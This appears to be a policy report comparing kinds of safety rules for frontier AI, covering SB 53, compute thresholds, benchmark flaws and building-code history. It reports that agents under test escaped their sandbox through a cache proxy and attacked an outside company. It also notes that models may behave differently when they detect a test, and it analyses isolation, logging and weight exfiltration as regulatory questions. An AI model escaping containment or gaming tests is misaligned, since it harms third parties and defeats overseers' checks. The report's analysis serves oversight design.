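# Outcome-based and disclosure-based AI rules as substitutes for builder expertise

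## Four kinds of safety rule and what each requires the rule-writer to know

Outcome-based and disclosure-based AI rules are laws that let the company that builds an AI model choose the technical method for making it safe. An outcome-based rule sets a result for the company to reach or avoid. A disclosure-based rule requires the company to publish or report information about its models and practices. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, similarly requires large developers to write, publish and follow their own safety plans. Such laws are attractive because they could let legislators and officials regulate the most advanced AI without having built any. The worry is that they leave the hard judgments to the companies being regulated.

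A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models. SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), sets the threshold at more than 10^26 computing operations used in training. Even the people who train such a model cannot predict very well what it will be able to do, so they test it. In a capability evaluation, the tester gives the model a task, such as finding a security hole in software, and records how far it gets. The model being tested is often an agent, meaning that it can run programs and use a network over many steps without a person directing each one. Safeguards are measures meant to keep a model's dangerous abilities from causing harm. They include training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering what it receives and produces, testing it in a sealed environment (a "sandbox"), and protecting the model itself from theft.

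### The claim that only builders can write the rules

Two of the leading developers have long argued that safety work has to happen at the frontier. OpenAI's 2018 Charter says that the company must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to address the effects of highly autonomous AI on society, and that policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. OpenAI (2025) quoted that sentence in a letter to California's Attorney General about its corporate structure.

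Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argues that nobody knows how to train very powerful systems to behave well in all conditions, so safety has to be studied by training and testing models. Small models are poor substitutes for large ones, which differ from them in kind and change suddenly as they grow. Some safety methods work only on large models, and the most serious problems may appear only in systems near human ability. Methods for finding and fixing these problems are also "extremely hard to plan out in advance", so a company has to find them by trial and error and then needs institutional knowledge to get them into a working system quickly. In *The Checklist*, Sam Bowman, a safety researcher at Anthropic, likewise writes that the company's safety work depends "in large part on our access to frontier technology".

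Both companies were explaining why they build frontier models. Extending their reasoning to law takes a further argument, which in its strongest form goes roughly as follows. Writing a safety rule depends on predicting which test will expose a danger and which safeguard will hold. The evidence for such predictions comes from training runs, abandoned experiments and near misses. Most of it is inside a few companies, and much of it was never written down. Someone who has never trained a frontier model cannot tell a demanding test from one that a dangerous model would pass. Their rules will therefore require measures that do not work, or that stopped working a generation of models ago, and developers will see this and treat compliance as paperwork. On this view, only people who have trained frontier models can write credible safety rules.

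Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepts a milder version in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Crediting the economist Friedrich Hayek, he notes that regulators often lack the information they need, and he argues that detailed AI legislation in 2023 or 2024 ran a high risk of imposing pointless requirements while missing the real dangers. But his account also weakens the strong version. He writes that in those years it was unclear even to Anthropic what form the risks would take and how best to test for them. If so, nobody, including the builders, knew enough to write a good technical rule. Amodei now wants compulsory testing by qualified third parties and a government power to block the release of a model that fails, which suggests he thinks outsiders can judge whether a model is safe.

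The argument also conflates having built a model with having access to one. Most of Anthropic's reasons in 2023 were reasons to work with large models, which a developer can let an outsider do. Amodei has since proposed this. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes his September 2026 plan to put independent evaluators inside the companies, with the ongoing access of an employee. Access alone does not supply the institutional knowledge of what usually goes wrong and where, which is the part of builder expertise that a regulator would find hardest to get.

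The person who knows the most about a danger can still be the wrong one to decide how much of it others should bear, because they may have an interest in the decision. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Amodei's remark that AI companies have "the greatest expertise on how to use those models". He made the remark in a passage where he names the companies themselves as a source of risk.

Lawmakers accept part of the developers' case. The California legislature wrote in the findings of SB 53 that policymakers can "leverage industry expertise" and that collective safety will depend in part on developers taking due care. In September 2026, five legislators published an open letter to similar effect. Three of them, Alex Bores of New York, Daniel Didech of Illinois and Scott Wiener of California, wrote their states' AI safety laws, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish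 safety pact* (2026). Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) wrote that the frontier labs "have the technical expertise and the moral responsibility" to act, and should agree among themselves on a framework for pacing their work. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, also wants the labs to design such mechanisms voluntarily before the US government steps in, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports. The legislators, however, asked for independent third parties to verify the pact and wrote that it would not replace action by governments.

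### One hazard, four rules

Long before AI, regulators of slaughterhouses and chemical plants dealt with companies that knew more than they did. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) sort rules by when government intervenes in a company's work. A prescriptive rule, which they call technology-based, applies when the company acts, specifying the technology or steps to use. An outcome-based rule, or performance standard, applies at the end, setting a result the company must achieve or avoid. A management-based rule applies at the start, requiring the company to analyse its own hazards and plan against them. This report treats disclosure duties as a fourth kind, although Coglianese and Lazer do not.

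The four kinds of rule are easier to compare when they address the same hazard. In this example, a developer is testing how well an agent can hack, and the agent escapes the test environment and gets into other people's computers. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents did this in July 2026. The four rules below are illustrations and don't come from any statute.

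The prescriptive rule reads, *A developer shall test the hacking ability of agents only on machines that have no connection to an outside network.* An inspector can check it with modest training, but the rule-writer needs to know what counts as a connection. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's agents got out through a cache proxy, a server that keeps local copies of files so that the machines behind it need not fetch them from the internet. A ban on direct connections alone would have left that route open, and to ban proxies as well, the rule-writer would need to know which legitimate tests depend on them. The rule-writer would also have to keep up with changes in the technology. Coglianese and Lazer expect prescriptive rules to do well where companies operate alike and their technology stays stable, and frontier AI technology is plainly not stable.

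An outcome-based rule might read: *No agent under test shall gain access to a computer whose owner has not agreed to it.* Someone who has never heard of a sandbox could write this rule. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2004), which summarises a workshop of regulators and researchers, traces such rules back to the Code of Hammurabi, under which a builder had to make the walls of a house solid. Enforcing the rule requires more knowledge, since an official must learn of the intrusion and trace it to the agent. The state needs technical knowledge sooner if it wants to act before the harm occurs. The article contrasts smokestacks, whose emissions a device can measure continuously, with rare catastrophes such as reactor accidents, where regulators can only predict performance from models. Suppose the legislature tightens the rule: *In 1,000 attempts under the supervision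 of approved testers, the agent shall leave the test environment no more than once.* The rule's author now has to know how 1,000 staged attempts relate to the danger outside the test, and why one escape is tolerable and two are not. Some workshop participants thought that a good outcome-based rule and a good prescriptive rule might in some cases require nearly the same knowledge from government.

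*A developer shall identify the ways in which an agent under test could reach outside computers, choose controls for each, set the point at which staff must stop a test, and follow the resulting plan.* This management-based rule copies the structure of American food-safety law. Since 1996 the US Department of Agriculture has required meat and poultry plants to find the points in their own process where contamination could enter or be stopped, set a limit for each point, monitor it and correct any breach. The rule-writer needs to know what elements a sound plan must have, but can leave the details to the plant. Coglianese and Lazer see the strongest theoretical case for this approach where government can neither measure the result nor settle on a technology. Frontier AI fits this description fairly well, since its methods keep changing and its severe harms are rare. But they caution that companies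 don't automatically have a motive to spend money on public safety or reveal what they know, so the gains are only potential until a regulator can make sure that a company plans in earnest and carries out its plan.

Management-based rules vary widely in how much they leave to the company. A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals required companies to write a plan for using less of them, but companies did not have to follow the plan, and the public could not read it. Under meat safety rules, which are also management-based, inspectors can review a plant's plan and records, take their own samples, and find a violation if the plant ships spoiled food.

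*A developer shall publish a description of how it isolates agents under test, and shall report every case in which an agent reaches an outside computer.* Under this disclosure duty, a developer with poor isolation complies by describing it truthfully. Coglianese and Lazer classify such duties by purpose. If the purpose is to inform the public, disclosure is itself the goal, and the regulator must still choose how to secure it. If the purpose is to make managers notice and address a harm, Coglianese and Lazer count the duty as an elementary form of management-based rule. The rule-writer has to know what to ask and which events developers should report. Readers then need enough expertise to judge from the published description whether the isolation is any good. Developers have seen advantages in disclosure rules. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI*, for example, recommends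 public visibility into safety practices "while preserving private sector agility".

Actual laws mix these kinds. US railway rules specify a crash-absorbing design for passenger cars and how much impact it must absorb. SB 53 combines a management-based duty to write and follow a plan with a disclosure duty to publish the plan and report on it.

### The four decisions inside any safety rule

Whichever kind of rule a legislature picks, somebody has to settle four questions before it can protect anyone: how much risk is acceptable, how to measure that risk, which safeguards to use, and whether the developer has applied those safeguards and they work. These questions require different knowledge, and the case for builder expertise is much stronger for some than for others.

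The case for relying on builders' expertise is weakest for acceptable risk. Experience of training models helps a person estimate how likely a harm is and what it would cost to reduce it, but not how much danger a city should accept in exchange for better software. Coglianese and colleagues report participants making the general point that, after all the modelling, "policymakers must still decide how much safety to require". In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026) proposes that a citizens' assembly independent of both the labs and national governments make a related decision, how fast frontier AI should advance. Still, a legislature can appear to have settled the acceptable risk when it has settled only half of it. SB 53 defines the size of harm that counts as catastrophic (more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion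 in property damage, in a single incident) but leaves each large developer to define the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose such a risk.

Builders have the most to offer in measurement. Someone must choose the tasks, decide how hard to push the model, and judge whether a failure means that the model lacks the ability or that the tester gave up too early. Self-interest can also bias these judgments without any dishonesty. One participant in the workshop warned of "legitimate self-delusion," in which a company builds a predictive model, interprets the results in its own favor, and sincerely concludes that its approach is safe.

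Choosing safeguards requires detailed knowledge of the system. The case for leaving that choice to the developer is strong, even if one distrusts the developer, because the developer knows its own system and can change a safeguard in days, while a legislature needs years.

An auditor can check whether a developer applied its safeguards by comparing records with the plan. Whether those safeguards are adequate for the risk is a separate, technical question that again depends on measurement. For example, an auditor can confirm that a monitoring program ran throughout a test, as the plan promised, without knowing whether the program would have detected an agent escaping.

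The table shows where each decision falls in the basic form of each rule. A legislature can move any of these decisions by adding an approval power, an audit or a numerical limit.

| Decision | Prescriptive rule | Outcome-based rule | Management-based rule | Disclosure duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much risk is acceptable | Rule-writer, often without stating it | Rule-writer, in the required result | Developer, within any limit in the law | Developer |
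| How to measure it | Rule-writer, when choosing the method; often nobody afterwards | Rule-writer or regulator; in practice often the developer when the harm is too rare to count | Developer, under headings that the law lists | Developer, unless the law fixes what to report |
| Which safeguards to use | Rule-writer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Whether the developer applied them | Inspector | Nobody need ask, if the result is good | Developer first, then an inspector or auditor if the law provides one | Developer; outsiders see what it publishes |
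| Whether they work | Rule-writer, who assumed so in advance | Regulator, from the result | Developer, unless an official may judge adequacy | Developer; readers may form a view |

A prescriptive rule can give the public less control than it appears to. A rule-writer who requires a safeguard without measuring what it achieves has accepted some level of risk without knowing what that level is. Participants in the workshop called such a rule a "fig leaf" over the uncertainty.

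In the other three columns the developer chooses the safeguards, so someone who has never trained a model can write the rule. It is much less clear whether public bodies can still decide how much risk is acceptable, how to measure it, and whether the safeguards work. The company that designs a safeguard usually designs the test for it, and knows better than anyone how much danger remains. Coglianese and colleagues report a concern that as the analysis grows more complex, fewer people can take part in the decision, until government either hires outside experts or accepts the company's analysis too readily. But a meat inspector can take a sample without having designed the plant. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, describes SB 53 as a similar division of labour, in which companies design their risk practices because they hold much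 of the expertise, and government bodies verify what the companies claim. This division works only if the verifiers can reach a judgment independently of the developer.

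## Rules that name the technical method

The person who writes a prescriptive rule makes the technical judgment. They choose a safeguard, a test or a number, and an inspector later checks whether the developer did what the rule says. For example, whoever set a speed limit of 70 miles an hour had to think about what speed is safe, but the officer with the speed camera does not. Laboratory safety is a case closer to AI. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung et al., 2024) describes how the US biosafety manual sorts biological agents into levels and lists containment measures for each, including where a laboratory should place its handwashing sinks. An inspector can check the sinks without knowing any virology, but can't tell if the manual is wrong about how infections spread.

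### The argument from variety

Cary Coglianese, the law professor who developed the classification above with David Lazer, thinks such rules are a poor fit for AI. In *Regulating Multifunctionality*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) compare a foundation model to a Swiss army knife that can change the shape of its own blades. They argue that models differ in architecture, and that engineers keep finding new uses for architectures built for one job. The transformer, for example, was designed for language but also works on images and protein folding. Small changes in training data or hardware can alter a model's behaviour unpredictably, and engineers may be unable to produce the same model twice. Users then apply the model to purposes its developer never considered, each with its own risks. If developers are often surprised by what their models can do, a regulator can hardly foresee the problems well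 enough to prescribe a remedy for each.

A fixed rule can also worsen the problem it is meant to solve. Coglianese and Crum's *Leashes, not guardrails* gives the example of a ban on using race as a variable in AI systems. A model can still learn to discriminate by using postcodes that correlate with race, and the ban may stop the developer from checking whether it does.

The variety of uses is a strong argument against rules that tell developers how to design and train a model, the kind of rule Coglianese and Crum mainly have in mind. It is a much weaker argument against rules about the building and network that house the model. A rule about who may copy the model file hardly depends on how the model is used, unlike a rule about what a chatbot should tell a restaurant customer with an allergy. Coglianese and Crum also leave room for targeted prescriptive rules alongside a management-based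 one. For instance, the law might require a chatbot to give the details of a crisis hotline when a user asks how to harm themselves.

### Principles first, rules later

Schuett and his co-authors recommend that the law begin with high-level principles, such as a duty to keep frontier AI systems "safe and secure", and let developers work out how to comply. Regulators and third parties would closely monitor how developers do this, while the state urgently builds its own expertise. As good practice emerges, regulators would replace the principles with specific rules.

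Schuett and colleagues argue that how specific a requirement should be depends on how well people understand the risk, whether anyone knows what behaviour reduces it, how much companies need legal certainty, and how closely companies' interests match the public's. They apply these criteria to nine safety practices and get different answers. They would keep rules on capability evaluations abstract, because the field is "currently more art than science" and a developer's own staff know best how to draw out what their model can do. They would make reporting duties quite specific already, since it is fairly clear what a government needs to know and companies have reasons to withhold it. Security rules would be more specific than those on evaluations but less specific than those on reporting.

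The plan depends on officials finding it much easier to judge whether a company's practice is adequate than to specify the practice themselves. Schuett and colleagues state this assumption but do not demonstrate it. If they are wrong, the early years of the scheme amount to self-regulation. Regulation can also move from rules to principles. American nuclear regulators began with detailed requirements and moved towards principles from the 1990s. Three Mile Island had shown that the requirements did not prevent major accidents, and many still thought them too burdensome. AI regulators start with less expertise than the industry, whereas Schuett and colleagues point out that nuclear regulators started with more, because the military had developed the technology.

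### A number in the statute: 10^26 operations

SB 53 is mostly not prescriptive. Its one prescriptive element is a technical quantity, the threshold of 10^26 computing operations, which determines whose models the law covers. The threshold doesn't specify how to make a model safe.

Engineers estimate the computation used in training with a simple formula:

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

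Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and the active ones are those it uses on any given token, a token being a word or a fragment of one. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. A model with 1 trillion active parameters, trained on 16.7 trillion tokens, therefore just reaches the threshold:

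6 × (1 × 10^12) × (1.67 × 10^13) ≈ 1.0 × 10^26

A legislator can do this sum with no experience of training models. Deciding what to count is slightly harder. The law firm Orrick explains in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) that the total under SB 53 includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training in which the model makes attempts and the successful ones are rewarded) and other material modifications. Suppose the developer in the example stops at 15 trillion tokens. The model has used 9 × 10^25 operations, so the law doesn't cover it. If the developer then uses more than 10^25 operations on reinforcement learning, the law does cover it. An official needs the developer's records to determine whether a model is covered.

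The bigger problem is that developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. If the amount needed falls by a constant factor k each year, a model that needs 10^26 operations today would need 10^26/k^t operations t years from now.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Needed after one year | Needed after two years | A model of that size after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 333 billion active parameters, 5.6 trillion tokens |
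| 6 times | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 167 billion active parameters, 2.8 trillion tokens |

Within two years, a developer could match a model trained today at the threshold using one-ninth of the computation, or one thirty-sixth at the faster rate, and SB 53 would not apply to the new model.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. That is a gain of 2.8 times a year, with a plausible range of 1.8 to 5.3. Over two years, the computation needed would fall by a factor of 3.3 at the slow end of the range and 28 at the fast end. The sixfold rate in the table is just above the annual range, but it is still worth considering because the estimate is based on data up to 2023 and on how well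 models predict text, so it leaves out later gains from reinforcement learning.

How much the erosion matters depends on the threshold's purpose. A fixed number meant to cover the most capable models of the day may eventually cover too many, because companies keep spending more on training and models well behind the frontier will cross the line. If the aim is instead to cover every model with a certain dangerous ability, the number will miss more of them each year. The California Legislature anticipated this second problem, writing in the findings of SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that further legislation may then be needed.

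SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, tried to solve this by letting an agency reset the threshold. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill's initial threshold of 10^26 operations would have lasted only until 2027, when a new state body, the Frontier Model Division, would have set the figure. An agency can revise a number faster than a legislature can, but it has to employ people who know what the new number should be. The bill also covered a model only if the computation cost more than $100 million. At 10^26 operations, that is one dollar per 10^18 operations, so once the market price fell below that, the law would no longer have covered a model just over the computing threshold. The developer was to assess the cost itself, "reasonably", so applying the two numerical thresholds would still have depended partly on the company's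 judgment.

### A test in the statute: SWE-bench Verified

A rule that sets a computing threshold goes out of date more slowly than one that names a test. In 2025, a legislature could have passed this rule: *A developer shall test every frontier model on SWE-bench Verified, and shall apply additional safeguards to any model that solves 90 per cent of the problems.* None did, but it would have been a sensible choice. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects. The model writes a fix for each problem, and automated tests check it. OpenAI released the set in 2024 after human programmers had screened the problems, and developers routinely reported their models' scores on it.

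In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the SWE-bench Verified benchmark and said the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. Epoch AI (2026), a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports the findings in *SWE-bench Verified*, as does The Decoder in an article on OpenAI's wish to retire the benchmark. The audit covered 138 problems that models often failed, 27.6% of the set. At least 59.4% of these had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems during training. Epoch rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September.

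Under the imaginary statute, a model that solved every problem correctly might have scored as low as 83.6% and never triggered the additional safeguards, because about 82 of the 500 problems had tests that could reject a correct answer. A weaker model that had memorised the answers might have triggered them. Officials could not have fixed the rule by lowering the pass mark, because one fault lowers scores and the other raises them. Developers would have kept running a test that the company behind it had disowned until the legislature amended the law.

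A developer found these faults, but a competent programmer who has never trained a model can also tell when a test rejects a correct solution. The discovery therefore does little to show that only builders can write the rules. Showing that a model has seen a problem before is easier for a developer, which has the training data, though an outsider can look for signs of it by asking the model to reproduce the original fix. An agency with good programmers could plausibly keep a list of approved tests and remove the bad ones. Because a legislature could not do this, there is good reason to keep the names of tests out of statutes.

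### What prescription does well

These two examples make prescriptive rules look worse than they are. In the Mercatus Center working paper *Performance Standards vs. Design Standards*, Montgomery, McLaughlin and colleagues (2019) generally prefer rules that set a result, but they accept that a company can be confident of approval if it installs what a prescriptive rule names. They also suggest that agencies may choose prescriptive rules because they are easier to analyse, monitor and enforce. An agency with three inspectors and no machine-learning staff can enforce a requirement for a locked door.

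A named safeguard is also hard to reinterpret. A company that writes its own safety plan can weaken it the next year, and a company told to be "safe and secure" can interpret that phrase however suits it. If the rule names the safeguard, the main dispute is whether the company has it in place. Enforcers can still have some discretion, though. Montgomery and colleagues cite research on building codes so detailed that inspectors had to choose which provisions to enforce, which suggests that a list of prescriptive rules for AI should be short.

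The best reason for such a list is that it sets a minimum standard. Under a management-based rule, a developer that analyses its hazards badly will write a bad plan and may follow it faithfully. A few fixed requirements would catch the most basic omissions whatever the plan contained. They would also keep a careful company from being put at a disadvantage by a rival that saved money by skipping those precautions.

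A law can keep requiring a named safeguard after it has stopped being useful. Legislatures often address this with an equivalency clause, which lets a company use another method if it achieves the same goal. Montgomery and colleagues note that such clauses create search costs and uncertainty for companies. For AI, they also require somebody to judge whether the alternative is as good, which is the problem prescription was supposed to avoid.

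### Weights, logs and sealed test systems

Prescriptive rules suit practices that change slowly even when models change fast. Protecting a model's weights, keeping logs and isolating test systems are plausible candidates.

The weights are the values of a model's parameters, so a thief who copies them gets the model without paying to train it. A rule might require two named employees to approve any copy of the full weights and the developer to keep a list of every copy. Bank security staff would find these controls familiar. A rule might also cap the rate at which data can leave the machines that hold the weights. A trillion parameters stored at two bytes each take up 2 terabytes, so at one megabyte a second a thief would need about 23 days to get them out. Whoever sets the cap has to know how much traffic the machines legitimately send and how far a thief could compress the file. The developer's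 network engineers can say how much legitimate traffic there is, and an outside engineer can measure it.

On security, AI builders may know less than specialists outside the industry. Schuett and colleagues observe that experts have already drafted fairly prescriptive guidelines for protecting AI systems, probably because national security specialists know a great deal about the subject, some of it classified. Those specialists have experience with attacks by foreign states that many people in the AI industry lack. Schuett and colleagues still do not recommend highly specific rules, because security depends heavily on implementation details and nobody is sure how well AI-specific defences work.

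Writing a logging rule takes even less knowledge of models. *A developer shall record every command that an agent under test runs and every network connection it makes, and shall store the record where the agent cannot alter it.* An experienced systems administrator could have written most of that rule twenty years ago. Builder expertise becomes useful next, when someone has to decide which patterns in millions of log lines should trigger an alarm.

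Isolation is the hardest of the three, because a system can appear isolated and still let an agent out. OpenAI's agents left their test environment through the cache proxy, then attacked the AI company Hugging Face. An inspector looking only for direct connections could have approved that environment.

This objection is decisive against a rule that uses the word "isolated" without defining it. A better draft would forbid any machine running the agent to exchange data with an outside network, *directly or through any other machine*. That wording rules out a proxy, and writing it takes only ordinary network knowledge, since proxies exist to pass data between machines. But a network engineer may not know how good the agent is at finding flaws in the software that forms the barrier. A firewall with an undiscovered flaw may stop a mediocre hacker but not a better one. Requiring the machines to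 be physically disconnected makes the rule depend much less on an estimate of the agent's skill.

Disconnecting tests from the internet would require staff to copy in advance all the software an agent might need, and some tests make sense only on the live internet. Developers would ask for exemptions, and deciding which to grant takes someone who understands what the tests are for. So a person with ordinary security knowledge can write the rule, but probably cannot handle the exemptions alone.

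Even the better draft describes how the machines should be connected, which can change whenever engineers add a server or open a port. The state can therefore learn little from an inspection in March about a test in July. The law could require a separate team to try to break out before each major test, though people may miss a route that a capable agent would find. It could also require a record of all traffic at the boundary, kept on a machine that the agent cannot reach. That record would not prevent an escape, but if the developer also had to have someone watch it, that person could detect one within minutes.

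## Rules that set a required outcome

An outcome-based rule sets a required result and lets the developer decide how to achieve it. The rule's writer can require AI agents to stay out of other people's computers during testing without knowing what a proxy is. American governments have favoured this approach for decades. In 1993 President Bill Clinton ordered federal agencies to set objectives instead of methods where feasible, and Montgomery and colleagues note that every later administration up to 2019 left the order in place. The usual arguments for such rules are that a company can choose the cheapest method and adopt a better one without waiting for the law to change. There is little evidence that they work better in practice. Coglianese (2017), in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, calls the case for them "largely theoretical and conjectural", and Coglianese and colleagues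 searched for but did not find a systematic study comparing them with prescriptive rules.

### From the result to the penalty

Montgomery and colleagues, drawing on Hemenway, say that a rule setting a required outcome needs a requirement in words, a criterion in numbers, and a test. For AI, it helps to split the criterion into what the enforcer measures and how much of it the law allows, and to add what happens to a company that fails. The five parts are then the result, the measure, the limit, the test and the consequence.

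The required outcome is the easiest part of these rules to write. Montgomery and colleagues write that one of them often heard at the Federal Aviation Administration that the purest performance standard is "Be safe." The EU's requirement that developers mitigate systemic risks is nearly as vague. Such rules leave whoever enforces them to decide what counts as compliance. Coglianese and Crum observe that a broad binding principle works much like liability after the fact, because nobody can measure compliance with it in advance.

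The measure is what the enforcer counts to check whether the company reached the result. In an example from Coglianese and colleagues, an aviation rule could count injuries from crashes or require engines powerful enough to reach cruising altitude quickly. For an escaping agent, the measure could be the damage to outsiders, the number of outside computers it entered, or the number of escapes in staged tests. Using staged escapes gives officials more events to count and an earlier warning, provided that staged escapes track real damage. Participants in the workshop that Coglianese and colleagues summarised said regulators sometimes lack a good understanding of even the link between emissions and human health.

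The limit is the amount the law tolerates. A railway regulator could require that plants beside a track not become a fire hazard, or it could require three feet of clearance, which an inspector can check with a tape measure. Limits for AI have to account for how much people use the system. If a developer's agents performed a million tasks a day, even a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean about 100 failures a day.

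Test designers have to decide details such as which version of the model to use, which tools to give it and how much time to allow it, and builders can help most with these decisions.

A legislature needs much less technical help to choose the consequence of missing the required outcome. If a company saves $100 million by skipping a safeguard, and officials catch one such company in ten, the fine must exceed $1 billion to make skipping it unprofitable. Blocking the release of a model that fails the test is simpler, as long as the test happens before release.

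### Why a catastrophe cannot be the measure

An outcome-based rule could take its wording from SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk: *No frontier model shall contribute to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people.* Few people would object to that outcome, but it is close to useless as a measure because officials can count such an incident only after the harm the law was meant to prevent has happened.

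Years without an incident are also weak evidence of safety. If the chance of a disaster were 1 per cent a year, a decade would pass without one about 90 per cent of the time (0.99^10 ≈ 0.90). Even at 10 per cent a year, which most people would find intolerable, a decade would pass without a disaster about 35 per cent of the time (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35).

The rule must therefore rely on an estimate of the risk, or on a test for some more common failure that could lead to disaster. To estimate the yearly risk of an AI-assisted attack, an analyst might multiply four probabilities: that someone tries (0.2), that they get past the safeguards (0.1), that the model gives them help they could not have found elsewhere (0.1), and that the attack then succeeds (0.05). The product is 1 in 10,000. The developer holds most of the evidence for the second and third figures. If each of the four figures is three times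 too low, the true risk is 81 times as high, or about 1 in 120.

Fire engineers face a similar problem. Coglianese and colleagues note that a model of a burning building rests on assumptions about how people react to an alarm and on a value judgment about what temperature is acceptable, and that nobody can simulate every scenario. Some workshop participants thought formal risk estimates required large amounts of data, while others thought them most valuable when data were scarce, since officials have to decide anyway.

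An estimate makes assumptions visible but works poorly as a legal limit. If a company must keep its estimated risk below 1 in 10,000 and supplies the four figures itself, it can probably find defensible figures that put the estimate below that limit.

### How many clean trials are enough

Testing for a more common failure gives firmer numbers. Suppose that every trial has the same unknown probability p of failure and that the trials are independent. The chance that all n trials pass is then:

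(1 − p)^n

A tester who has seen no failures wants to know how high p could be before a clean run became implausible. The usual convention is to call a result implausible if it had less than a 5 per cent chance of happening. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives, when p is small:

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

If a system completes n trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, for example, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below about 1 in 100.

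| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Cost at $10 a trial |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | $3,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $30,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | $300,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | $30 million |

The $10 figure is an assumption, and a long task for a capable agent could cost far more. But developers have an advantage over builders of houses or reactors, because they can run thousands of copies of the same system at once.

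Allowing even one failure weakens the result. Under the rule discussed earlier, an agent may escape no more than once in 1,000 attempts. An agent with a true escape rate of 1 in 500 would pass about 41 per cent of the time. A pass would justify 95 per cent confidence only that the escape rate was below about 1 in 210.

A statistician who has never trained a model can do all these sums. Knowing whether the assumptions hold is harder. If the 30,000 trials consist of 300 scenarios run 100 times each, and the outcome depends mainly on the scenario, they may provide little more evidence than 300 independent trials, which would put the bound close to 1 in 100. Attackers also don't pick their methods at random. Someone who finds a request that gets past a safeguard will use it again and may share it. Strictly speaking, the count should also restart from zero whenever the developer retrains the model.

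The bound applies only to behaviour under test conditions, so it fails if real use differs from those conditions or if the model behaves differently when it detects a test.

Someone therefore has to choose scenarios that resemble real use, including uses that nobody has tried yet. Builders know a lot about what makes a model fail, but people who investigate fraud or break into computer networks for a living may know more about what attackers will try. A good regulator should be able to hire people who can make this judgment.

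### New Zealand's leaky buildings

New Zealand tried outcome-based rules on a large scale. Its Building Act of 1991 introduced a national code, in force from January 1993, that set out how buildings should perform. Builders could follow approved documents or propose an "alternative solution". A council or private certifier used comparisons, tests and expert advice to judge whether the alternative met the code. Layton, in *Regulating the Building Industry*, stresses that the reform was neither hasty nor unusual. Its origins went back to the late 1970s, and Britain, Japan and Australia made similar changes around the same time.

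Mediterranean-style houses became popular in New Zealand from the mid-1990s. They had no eaves and a continuous outer skin, usually of fibre cement, stucco or plaster-coated polystyrene, often with no cavity behind it to drain water. From 1995 the timber frames were often untreated. The country's wind drives rain into cracks and joints, and the trapped water rotted the frames. According to Layton, the accounting firm PwC estimated in 2009 that between 22,000 and 89,000 homes built since 1992 had the problem. Its central forecast was 42,000 homes, which would cost NZ$11.3 billion to repair.

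Officials could not judge whether an unfamiliar wall would stay dry for years. *Weathertight buildings* (Zuccollo and Hensen, 2012) describes a lack of physical testing and a reluctance to believe early evidence of failure, even though builders overseas had already met the problem. The industry had adopted the new cladding and the untreated timber separately, for different reasons, and each change removed a defence against moisture. Even people who warned about individual changes did not foresee their combined effect. Builders did not understand the risk either, which suggests that building experience is not enough to write a good rule.

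An opinion piece in the trade magazine Building Today defends the code, claiming that no leaky building complied with it. If so, the code required the right result, but officials approved houses that didn't meet it, so the owners were no better protected.

The political scientist Peter May wrote about the crisis in a 2003 article subtitled *The Saga of Leaky Buildings*. In *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes* (2004), he argued that outcome-based rules can't be considered apart from the wider system that applies them. In *Regulatory regimes and accountability* (2007), he found gaps in accountability in fire, food and nuclear safety as well, and warned that they could let industries capture their regulators in subtle ways. In New Zealand, a 2009 government review cited by Layton found that designers thought meeting the code was the builder's job, while builders thought it was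 the council's.

The reform may still have been worth making. According to Zuccollo and Hensen, Layton put its net cost at about NZ$1.4 billion in 1991 terms and calculated that a productivity gain of 1.8 per cent a year would have covered it. New Zealand replaced the system in 2004, but Mumford (2010), in *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation*, describes the new one as still performance-based, though more conservative.

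Like builders, AI developers combine changes that look harmless separately, and they may not foresee the combined effect. AI is easier to regulate in other respects, since a staged attack can test a safeguard within hours, whereas a wall may need years of rain to show a fault. However, a country can repair 42,000 rotten houses, but if a regulator waits for the first failures before tightening an AI rule, those failures might be catastrophic.

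### Volkswagen's emissions software

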